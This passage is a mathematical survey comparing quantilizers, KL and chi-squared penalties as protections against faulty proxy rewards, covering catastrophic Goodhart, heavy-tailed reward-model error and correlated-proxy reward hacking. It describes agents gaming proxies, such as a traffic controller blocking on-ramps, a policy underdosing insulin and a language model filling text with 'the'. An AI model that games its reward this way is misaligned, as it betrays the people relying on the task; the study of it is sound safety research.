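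Concentrating the same average cost on fewer actions makes the KL guarantee much worse, but not the quantilizer's. The actual loss barely changes in these two cases. If the cost is rare and large enough, the KL guarantee can become worthless.

### Why a log-probability bonus gives one fixed action

Suppose that the bonus for resembling the demonstrations, which Carey's argument ruled out, were λ·ln γ(a) for each action, added to its proxy score. Common actions would get a small deduction and rare ones a large deduction. The agent would then maximize

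E_p[U + λ·ln γ].

This objective is linear in the probabilities, because doubling an action's probability doubles its contribution. Ortega and Lee point out that a linear objective always has a deterministic solution. The agent can take the action with the highest total every time.

The KL objective contains the same bonus and one more term:

E_p[U] − λ·KL(p‖γ) = E_p[U + λ·ln γ] − λ·E_p[ln p].

The extra term, −E_p[ln p], is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. With this term, the net deduction for an action is λ·ln(p(a)/γ(a)), which grows as the agent takes the action more often, so the agent does best by spreading its probability.

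In the boat race at λ = 1, the totals with the bonus are −0.69 for running aground, 0.08 for finishing and −0.30 for circling, so the agent always finishes and gets a true utility of 1. At λ = 0.5 the totals are −0.35, 0.54 and 0.85, so the agent always circles and gets a true utility of 0. The KL-regularized agent's behaviour changes gradually with λ instead of switching abruptly.

In the KL game, each total is also the guarantee of an agent that always takes the same action. If that action is a, the agent's KL divergence is −ln γ(a), so its guarantee is U(a) + λ·ln γ(a). The bonus therefore selects the best fixed action against the KL adversary. At λ = 1, that action's guarantee is 0.08, compared with 0.844 for the random policy, even though always finishing is the ideal behaviour in this race.

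When γ is uniform over a continuous range, every action gets the same bonus, so the agent maximizes the proxy and, as in the quantilizer's game, has no guarantee.

### Entropy or KL

Many reinforcement learning methods use no explicit base distribution and maximize E_p[U] plus λ times the entropy of p. With N possible actions, this equals the KL objective with a uniform γ, plus the constant λ·ln N. Because the constant doesn't depend on p, both objectives have the same optimal policy. Researchers nevertheless drew opposite conclusions about robustness from them.

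Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the entropy objective equals the policy's worst expected reward over a set of altered reward functions. In its simplest form, for a single decision, the set contains the errors for which

Σ_a e^{c(a)/λ} ≤ 1.

The sum has no weights from γ. Each term is positive, so if there is more than one action, every term must be below 1 and every c(a) must be negative. Every reward function in the set is therefore higher than the original for every action. The original isn't in the set, because c = 0 makes the sum equal N. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward the agent trains on. In an appendix, they also find that a larger λ makes the set smaller, which they call somewhat surprising. For changes in the environment, by contrast, they find that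 larger entropy coefficients give more protection.

Brekelmans and colleagues attribute the surprise to the missing base distribution. For example, when Eysenbach and Levine's agent chooses between two actions with rewards 2 and 1 at λ = 1, both objectives lead it to take the better action 73% of the time.

| | Better action | Other action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 | |
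| Worst case, entropy version | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Worst case, KL version | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

In the entropy version, the worst-case reward is higher than the highest original reward. In the KL version, the adversary lowers one of the two rewards and raises the other. The two guarantees differ by λ·ln N, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 here.

The constant also explains the effect of λ. When the condition includes γ, c = 0 always meets it, and any error that meets it at one value of λ also meets it at every higher value. Raising λ therefore enlarges the set of allowed errors, as expected, since the agent stays closer to γ. Without γ, the guarantee includes λ·ln N, which rises with λ, so fewer reward functions are high enough to satisfy it.

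Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without the entropy term both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well on the worst-case reward. This is weak evidence of protection against a faulty proxy, because the worst-case score is the entropy objective itself, and agents trained on that objective should be expected to do better on it.

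The entropy and KL results are both mathematically sound, but only the KL version protects against a proxy that overrates what the agent does. Eysenbach and Levine caution that, for both versions, protection against more reward functions isn't always desirable, since an agent that must be robust to everything may have to do nothing. They also prove that any robust policy is optimal for some entropy-regularized reward, so finding such a reward doesn't show that the designers' fears are reasonable. For a designer with good demonstrations, entropy has the further drawback of treating every available action as equally trustworthy, including those no demonstrator would take.

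## Rare, very large errors and the limits of the KL guarantee

The KL guarantee is weak against rare, large costs because a limit on the KL divergence does not limit the density ratio. The 0.1-quantilizer has a maximum density ratio of 10 and a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence can make a single rare event far more than 10 times as likely.

### Spending the KL budget on one event

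Suppose that γ causes a certain accident once in a million draws, and that a policy causes it 20% of the time and otherwise behaves like γ. The policy's KL divergence is

0.2·ln(0.2/0.000001) + 0.8·ln 0.8 ≈ 2.44 − 0.18 = 2.26 nats.

This is within the KL budget, even though the accident is 200,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer would cause the accident with probability at most 1 in 100,000 per draw.

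The KL budget allows this because the natural logarithm of 200,000 is only about 12. The table shows the highest probability each scheme allows for events of different rarity.

| Chance under γ | KL budget of 2.30 nats | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a billion | 13% | 0.000001% |

A KL-regularized agent will use this freedom if the proxy overrates the accident enough. Suppose that all other actions score 0 and λ = 0.1. The agent causes the accident 2% of the time if the accident's proxy score is 1, 20% of the time if it is about 1.24, and 77% of the time if it is 1.5. If the accident's true utility is −100, the agent loses about 20 on average at a score of 1.24, while the quantilizer loses at most 0.001. The average hidden cost under γ is about 0.0001, far below the allowance of 0.005 in the running example. The KL guarantee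 remains valid, but its correction term, λ·ln E_γ[e^{c/λ}], is about 100, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

The two schemes are closer in the running example, which has no such event. Each gets the highest score under its own kind of limit. When both have a largest density ratio of 10, the quantilizer scores 0.95 and the KL-regularized agent scores 0.90. When both have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats (λ ≈ 0.037), the KL-regularized agent averages 0.963 to the quantilizer's 0.95, but its largest density ratio is 27. With the fixed allowance of 0.005, that ratio gives a worst-case cost of 0.136, so its guaranteed score is 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the quantilizer.

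### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when γ itself produces very large errors too often. Heavy tails, such as those of power laws and the lognormal, shrink more slowly than any exponential, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The hidden cost c may be positive or negative here.

They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under γ, there are policies with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the chance of scoring above some threshold t to b/t, where b is the desired gain, and scales down the probability of everything else. Scores above t contribute at least b to the average, because each is larger than t. The KL divergence is at most about

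(b/t)·ln(1/Pr(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the product levels off. With a normal tail, the product keeps growing.

For example, suppose the chance of scoring above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 increases the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

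If the true utility V is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy score can grow without limit while the true utility is no better than under γ. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. V does not improve because, as they prove, the average of a light-tailed quantity returns to its value under γ as the KL divergence goes to zero. The result also applies to language models, which produce text one token at a time and usually receive a reward for the finished text, because any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some token-by-token policy.

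With a heavy-tailed proxy, Z = E_γ[e^{U/λ}] is infinite, so the penalized objective has no best policy at any λ. The policy an agent learns then depends on how it is trained, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training always finds a harmful one. They did produce a harmful policy in an experiment with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their proxy was a reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often "the" appeared. Although the training adjusted the KL penalty towards a fixed target, the proxy reward passed a billion and the text filled with "the".

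Clipping the reward would have prevented this, as they acknowledge. But a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Clipping affects a KL-regularized agent because the agent's probabilities depend on the size of each score. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it.

Another remedy is to count large density ratios more heavily. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is ln E_γ[(p/γ)^α]/(α − 1). It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer limits. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed budget at an order above 1 keeps the proxy score from growing without bound if the tail falls at least as fast as a stretched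 exponential. With a budget of 2.30 nats at order 2, which is equivalent to limiting the chi-squared divergence, the one-in-a-million accident happens at most 0.3% of the time.

### Light-tailed, independent error

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and the error are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the KL-regularized agent grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

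When the true utility V and the error c are independent under γ, the agent favours high true utility exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy, because its weight e^{U/λ} is the product of e^{V/λ} and e^{c/λ}. It also favours large errors, but this does not lower its expected true utility. If V and c are also normal under γ, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, their averages under the agent's policy rise by 4/λ and 1/λ, so four fifths of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true utility.

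The argument works only if both exponential averages stay finite as λ falls. An error whose tail shrinks like e^{−2x} counts as light-tailed, but its exponential average is finite only for λ above 0.5. So the result strictly requires tails thinner than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

### Conditioning on a high score

Kwa and colleagues repeat the analysis for an agent that draws from γ on the condition that U is at least t. This is a quantilizer, with q equal to the chance under γ of scoring at least t, and raising t without limit means sending q to zero. For independent V and c, they prove that:

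- the average true utility returns to its value under γ if the error's tail is slightly more regular than heavy-tailed and sufficiently heavier than V's;
- the average true utility grows without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit.

The first result is compatible with Taylor's bound, even though the bound also holds for heavy-tailed errors. A small example shows how. Suppose half of the actions in γ are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and every action has an independent, non-negative error averaging 0.5. The table gives the quantilizer's average true utility for three kinds of error. In the power-law case, the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)³.

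| q | Normal tail | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally for best-of-N selection when the true utility is bounded and the error is independent. The true utility approaches its best possible value with normal errors, plateaus with exponential tails, and returns to γ's average, here 0.5, with power-law tails.

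In the power-law column, Taylor's bound on the average error is 0.5/q. At q = 0.1 the average error is 2.1 and the bound is 5. At q = 0.000001 they are about 149 and 500,000. The bound holds at every q, but as q shrinks it becomes too loose to rule out a useless selection. Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as q approaches zero, which is a reason not to make q very small. In this example the best quantile is about 0.56, where the average true utility is 0.89. The KL-regularized agent has no corresponding safe setting for a power-law error, because Z is infinite at every λ.

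### When the error depends on quality

Unlike Taylor's bound, the favourable results for light-tailed errors assume that the error is independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues say that reward models seem to violate this assumption in practice. In their counterexample, true utility V is a standard normal variable and the proxy is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from actions in that range, so true utility no longer grows without limit. They give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because better actions within the range still reach high scores more often.

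Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a more realistic case in which answers are either correct or incorrect. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, taking the best of N helps at first and then does harm, even with normal distributions. Incorrect answers overtake at roughly

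N = exp((difference in means)²/(2·(difference in standard deviations)²)).

With means 1 apart, this happens at about 7 draws if the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and at about 270,000 draws if they are 1 and 1.2.

Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on true utility. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Independent power-law errors produce the weak form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case of the strong form. True utility averages 1 under γ and cannot fall below 0, and the error tends to be larger when true utility is lower. As the threshold on the proxy rises, average true utility approaches 0. The paper's formula implies that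 a quantilizer with a small q earns an average true utility of about q, compared with 1 for an agent that copies γ.

### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens and scored these with Starling. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's but could still be light.

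Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence was so improbable for Llama that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a quantilizer could sample from the top 0.00016% of Llama's responses.

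These measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't establish this, because they concern the scores U, not the errors U − V. They cover only two models, and no search can examine all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light tails would also leave unexplained why earlier experiments found that too much optimization against reward models reduced true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because the errors depend on quality.

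*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) makes tail estimates look less reliable. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric tail model or check whether their estimates were stable. Zhou's tests used toxicity scores, not reward models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to make the tail much heavier, but the difference almost vanished with 30,000. Confining scores between 0 and 1 also produced a spurious heavy tail, which disappeared after a transformation that removed the limits.

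Some papers use "heavy tail" in another sense. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), reward scores are bounded, and a heavy tail means that many responses to a prompt score close to the maximum. The paper estimates these tails for each prompt, but its estimates don't show how often a reward model makes extreme errors.

A more direct test is whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses contained a smaller share of correct answers than the full set. For two of these models, one of them a 7B Starling model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one about 17 percentage points less often than picking at random.

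Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. Their analysis predicts that selection eventually becomes harmful in that case. Neither study measured heavy-tailed error as Kwa and colleagues define it, but both found a relationship between error and quality that can make strong selection harmful even without heavy tails.

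Gui and colleagues also prove a limit on such tests. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the result of best-of-N selection by at most N·δ times the range of the true utility. With 32 responses, a one-in-a-million accident therefore barely changes the result, and a sample of 10,000 responses would miss it 99% of the time. Missing it is tolerable with a 0.1-quantilizer, because the probability of the accident is at most 1 in 100,000 per draw, however high its score. With a KL penalty, that probability depends on the accident's score, which the designer has probably never seen.

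## Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

A limit on the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under γ, lies between the quantilizer's cap on the largest ratio and the KL penalty on the ratio's average logarithm. It also requires a different assumption about the hidden cost, namely that the designers can bound its standard deviation under γ.

### A bound from the standard deviation

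Let L(a) = p(a)/γ(a) be the density ratio, and let the hidden cost have average m and standard deviation σ under γ. Since L averages 1 under γ,

E_p[c] − E_γ[c] = E_γ[(L − 1)·(c − m)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of L − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, and the average square of c − m is σ². So

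E_p[c] ≤ E_γ[c] + σ·√χ²(p‖γ).

For a 0.1-quantilizer, L is 10 on the top tenth of γ and 0 on the rest, so the divergence is 0.1·9² + 0.9·1² = 9. If the hidden cost has a standard deviation of 0.05, quantilizing raises its average by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The worst cost function is 0.15 above average on the top tenth of actions and about 0.017 below average on the others. Unlike Taylor's bound, this bound holds for costs of either sign.

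The one-in-a-million accident with a true utility of −100 gives the hidden cost a standard deviation of about 0.1, so at a chi-squared divergence of 9 the loss from the accident is at most about 0.3. But designers who estimated the standard deviation from a sample would usually see no accident, so their estimate would be close to zero.

If an adversary can choose any cost with mean 0 and standard deviation at most σ under γ, the agent's guarantee is E_p[U] − σ·√χ²(p‖γ). The adversary's best cost rises linearly with the density ratio p/γ and, as in the KL game, makes all the actions the agent takes equally good. The agent's best density ratio is therefore zero up to a cut-off value of U and rises linearly with U above it.

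In the running example with σ = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.79 and the ratio reaches 9.7 at the top score. The agent averages 0.931 and guarantees 0.814. The best quantilizer (q ≈ 0.14) and the best KL-regularized agent (λ ≈ 0.07) both guarantee 0.806 against the same adversary, so the shape of the reweighting makes little difference here.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers rarely know the hidden cost's standard deviation, and the proxy and true reward may not even share a scale. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that the two rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The rewards may differ by any amount in places the base policy rarely reaches.

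Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but an agent that maximizes it blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

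Their main theorem limits how much true reward can fall. Write Û and V̂ for the proxy and true utility after subtracting their averages under γ and dividing by their standard deviations. Then

E_p[V̂] ≥ (1/r)·(E_p[Û] − √(1 − r²)·√χ²(p‖γ)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives this bound too. Under γ, Û equals r·V̂ plus a remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation √(1 − r²). Moving from γ to p can raise the remainder's mean by at most √(1 − r²)·√χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from V̂.

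In the running example, the 0.1-quantilizer raises the average proxy score by 0.45, or 1.56 standard deviations. With r = 0.9, the remainder can account for at most 0.436 × 3 = 1.31 of that increase, so true utility rises by at least 0.28 standard deviations. Once r falls below about 0.85, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the quantilizer does at least as well as γ.

### Actions or occupancy measures

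For an agent that acts over many steps, p and γ in this theorem are occupancy measures. The usual penalty instead compares the policies' action probabilities in each state, and small differences can compound over many steps. Suppose the base policy gives a diabetic patient a reduced insulin dose half the time and the agent does so 60% of the time. The KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.02 nats at each step, but thirty reduced doses in a row are 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237 times as likely under the agent.

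Laidlaw and colleagues found this problem in a glucose simulator whose proxy puts weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give a general lower bound on true reward. The distinction disappears when a language model writes a single response to a prompt, because the whole response counts as one action. It may matter again for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

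Occupancy measures are harder to compare because nobody can calculate them directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio, and ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

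They tested it in five environments: the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training, where a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. "Occupancy" means states and actions together.

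| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
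| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy mattered most in the glucose simulator, where action penalties gave no improvement over the base policy and occupancy penalties cut the loss by about a third. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually mattered less. In language-model training, the 0.13 gap between the two was smaller than the 0.27 spread between runs with the KL penalty. When the penalty covered only the states visited, KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator (−10.24 against −10.68).

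The comparison also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength by the true reward it achieved, and a designer who could measure that reward would have less need for a proxy.

### The worst case over every correlated reward

Laidlaw's theorem gives a valid lower bound, but not the highest one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* solves the adversary's problem exactly. The adversary may pick any true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and the agent's guarantee becomes

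r·E_p[Û] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ²(p‖γ) − E_p[Û]²).

The subtracted term E_p[Û]² comes from splitting the true reward V̂ the other way round, into r·Û plus a remainder that the adversary chooses. The adversary wants the remainder to be low where the density ratio is high, but the remainder must be uncorrelated with Û under γ, so the adversary can't exploit the part of the density ratio that is proportional to Û. That part contributes E_p[Û]² to the chi-squared divergence, so it is subtracted from the penalty.

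For the 0.1-quantilizer in the running example, the exact guarantee is 0.286 standard deviations at r = 0.9, compared with 0.279 from Laidlaw's bound. At r = 0.5 both are negative, with the exact guarantee at −1.44 and Laidlaw's bound at −2.08. Relative to the standardized proxy score, Laidlaw's objective gives the penalty a weight of √(1 − r²), which never exceeds 1, while the maxmin objective gives it a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which grows without limit as the correlation weakens.

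A policy whose density ratio is linear in the score, with no cut-off, incurs no penalty. For example, if U is uniform between 0 and 1, the ratio 2u raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.67, and true utility must then rise by 0.58·r standard deviations. So in a single decision with bounded scores, any positive correlation permits some guaranteed gain. Over many steps, the environment limits which occupancy measures an agent can reach, and Laidlaw and colleagues caution that an improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

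A correlation under γ doesn't constrain the true reward of states and actions that the base policy never visits, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad. In theory, the divergence is infinite for a policy that visits them, which keeps the agent away, but in practice this depends on the discriminator detecting the visits. ORPO's original training gave the discriminator too few updates, and in the traffic simulator its policy spent about 0.04% of its time on state-action pairs that the base policy had not visited. Training the discriminator longer halved this, and the maxmin policy had no such visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged no such visits for any policy, but that may be only because it misses rare events.

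The next table compares the maxmin policy with ORPO in the same five environments. The worst-case columns use each environment's assumed r and give rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average, so the base policy scores 0.

| | True reward: base | ORPO | Maxmin | Worst case: ORPO | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
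| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The maxmin policy has the better worst case in all five environments, and ORPO has the higher true reward in three of them. The worst-case figures leave out trajectories with state-action pairs that the base policy never visited, so they understate the danger for policies that visit those pairs.

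Every worst case in the table is negative. An agent that copied the base policy would score exactly 0, so the maxmin optimum is at least 0, and training fell short of it in all five environments. The maxmin policies have much better worst cases than ORPO's, but they still do worse than the base policy on worst-case performance, the criterion that defines them.

Restricting the adversary gives better results. If designers know that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, they can let the adversary choose only the weights. The variant trained this way had worst-case rewards over those weights of 0.20 in the traffic simulator and 0.65 in the pandemic one, compared with −0.69 and −2.41 for ORPO. Designers can also use the adversary's chosen weights to see which features the policy could exploit.

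This protection depends on having the right list of features. When the adversary could also use features that appear only in the true reward, such as the political cost of lockdowns, the variant's worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The worst cases of the original maxmin policy, which assumes no features, barely changed.

### Errors from limited data

A reward model can also be wrong because it was trained on too few examples. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model fitted to human comparisons of responses drawn from γ. The model's error is small on average under γ but may be large elsewhere. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, its average error under another policy p grows at most with the square root of 1 + χ²(p‖γ). A chi-squared penalty therefore measures how much the designers should distrust the reward model for a given policy.

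Huang and colleagues use this to prove that an agent with such a penalty can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows with that one policy's *coverage coefficient*, 1 + χ², which is 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Standard KL-regularized methods may need data that cover every policy the agent could choose.

The difference comes from the size of the density ratios. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest ratio grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ under the chi-squared penalty, but can grow like e^{1/λ} under the KL penalty. At λ = 0.1, these ratios are around 10 and 22,000.

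Their main example has four actions. In one version of it, γ takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time, a worthless action 49% of the time, and each of two rare actions 0.5% of the time. One rare action is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data contain neither, and the reward model guesses the wrong way round. With λ = 0.1:

- The KL-regularized agent takes the bad rare action 60% of the time and earns 0.20, less than the 0.255 that γ earns.
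- An agent that pays λ times half the chi-squared divergence takes it 3% of the time and earns 0.48.

Raising λ helps the KL agent only up to a point. Its best result at any λ is about 0.42, because a penalty strong enough to stop it from choosing the bad action also makes it keep choosing the worthless one.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and compared the standard version with one that adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. They measured how often each model's summaries beat a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

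| λ | Passes over the data | KL only (DPO) | With chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting (first row), the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. The chi-squared version does much better when the penalty is weak or training is long. Some of this advantage arises because the methods are compared at the same λ, where the added term makes the total penalty stronger and keeps the model closer to γ. The experiment supports the claim that a chi-squared term makes a badly chosen λ less harmful, but not the claim that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

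Later work disputes how much data KL regularization needs. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a KL-regularized method can learn from data that cover only the optimal policy, if success is measured by the KL-regularized score. This coverage is also necessary, and *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes it too.

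These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, who measure success by true reward without the penalty. They show that KL regularization has no general defect in learning from limited data if designers accept the penalized score as their goal. The data required still grows with the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, which can be as large as e^{1/λ} when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Step, line and exponential

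Each of the three schemes is the best reply to an adversary under some limit on the errors. The table compares them.

| | Quantilizer | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity it limits | Largest density ratio | Variance of the density ratio under γ | Average logarithm of the density ratio under p |
| Errors it covers | Non-negative costs with a limited average under γ | Costs of either sign with a limited standard deviation under γ | Errors with E_γ[e^{c/λ}] ≤ 1 |
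| Density ratio as the score rises | Step from 0 to 1/q | Zero, then a straight line | Exponential curve |

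## Doubt about the world model instead of the reward

The quantilizer, the chi-squared penalty and the KL penalty all protect against errors in the reward. An agent can also have the right reward but a wrong model of what its actions lead to. Economists study a worst-case game for this second kind of error. The game also uses a KL divergence, but to restrain the adversary instead of the agent.

### Multiplier preferences

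Suppose an agent has a *reference model* m₀, which is its best guess at the probability of each outcome, but doesn't fully trust it. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed *multiplier preferences*, which value an act at

the smallest value, over all models m, of E_m[u] + θ·KL(m‖m₀),

where u is the utility of the act's outcome. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes a game that fits this rule. The agent picks an act, and then nature picks the model that hurts the agent most. Models further from m₀ cost nature more, at a price of θ per nat. A high θ means that the agent trusts m₀, and at θ = ∞ the agent simply maximizes expected utility.

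To find the minimum, let m*(s) = m₀(s)·e^{−u(s)/θ}/Z for each outcome s, with Z = E_{m₀}[e^{−u/θ}]. The steps that led to the KL-regularized agent's value then give, for any model m,

E_m[u] + θ·KL(m‖m₀) = −θ·ln Z + θ·KL(m‖m*).

The last term is zero when m = m* and positive otherwise. Nature therefore picks m*, which makes bad outcomes likelier, and the act is worth

−θ·ln E_{m₀}[e^{−u/θ}].

For example, suppose a safe act always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky act gives 1 with probability 0.6 under m₀ and otherwise 0. An agent that trusted m₀ would take the risky act, whose expected reward is 0.6. With θ = 0.5, E_{m₀}[e^{−2u}] is 0.6·e^{−2} + 0.4 ≈ 0.481, so the risky act is worth −0.5·ln 0.481 ≈ 0.366. Nature lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.17 and incurs a penalty of about 0.197. The safe act is still worth 0.5 because its reward is the same under every model, so the agent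 takes it with probability 1. The agent would switch to the risky act at θ ≈ 1.23, where nature lowers the chance of success only to 0.4.

The model nature chooses depends on the agent's act. If the agent bet on failure instead, nature would lower the chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.08. The worst-case chances of success and failure then add up to only 0.25, so no single belief about the chance of success can reproduce the agent's caution.

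### The same formula with its signs reversed

The KL-regularized agent's value, λ·ln E_γ[e^{U/λ}], is a soft maximum over actions. Replacing U with −u, λ with θ and γ with m₀, then negating the result, gives the multiplier value, which is a soft minimum over outcomes.

| | KL term on the policy | KL term on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for departing from the reference | The agent, for departing from γ | Nature, for departing from m₀ |
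| Which way the probabilities shift | Towards high-scoring actions | Towards bad outcomes |
| Coefficient near 0 | The agent maximizes the proxy | Only the worst possible outcome counts |
| Very large coefficient | The agent copies γ | The agent trusts m₀ and maximizes |
| Choice in the example | Risky act 55% of the time | Safe act every time |

The 55% is for λ = 0.5 and a base distribution that picks each act half the time, which give weights of e^{1.2} for the risky act and e^{1} for the safe one. This agent trusts the average payoff of 0.6 and would always take the risky act without the penalty. It would still take the risky act 55% of the time if that act paid 0.6 for sure.

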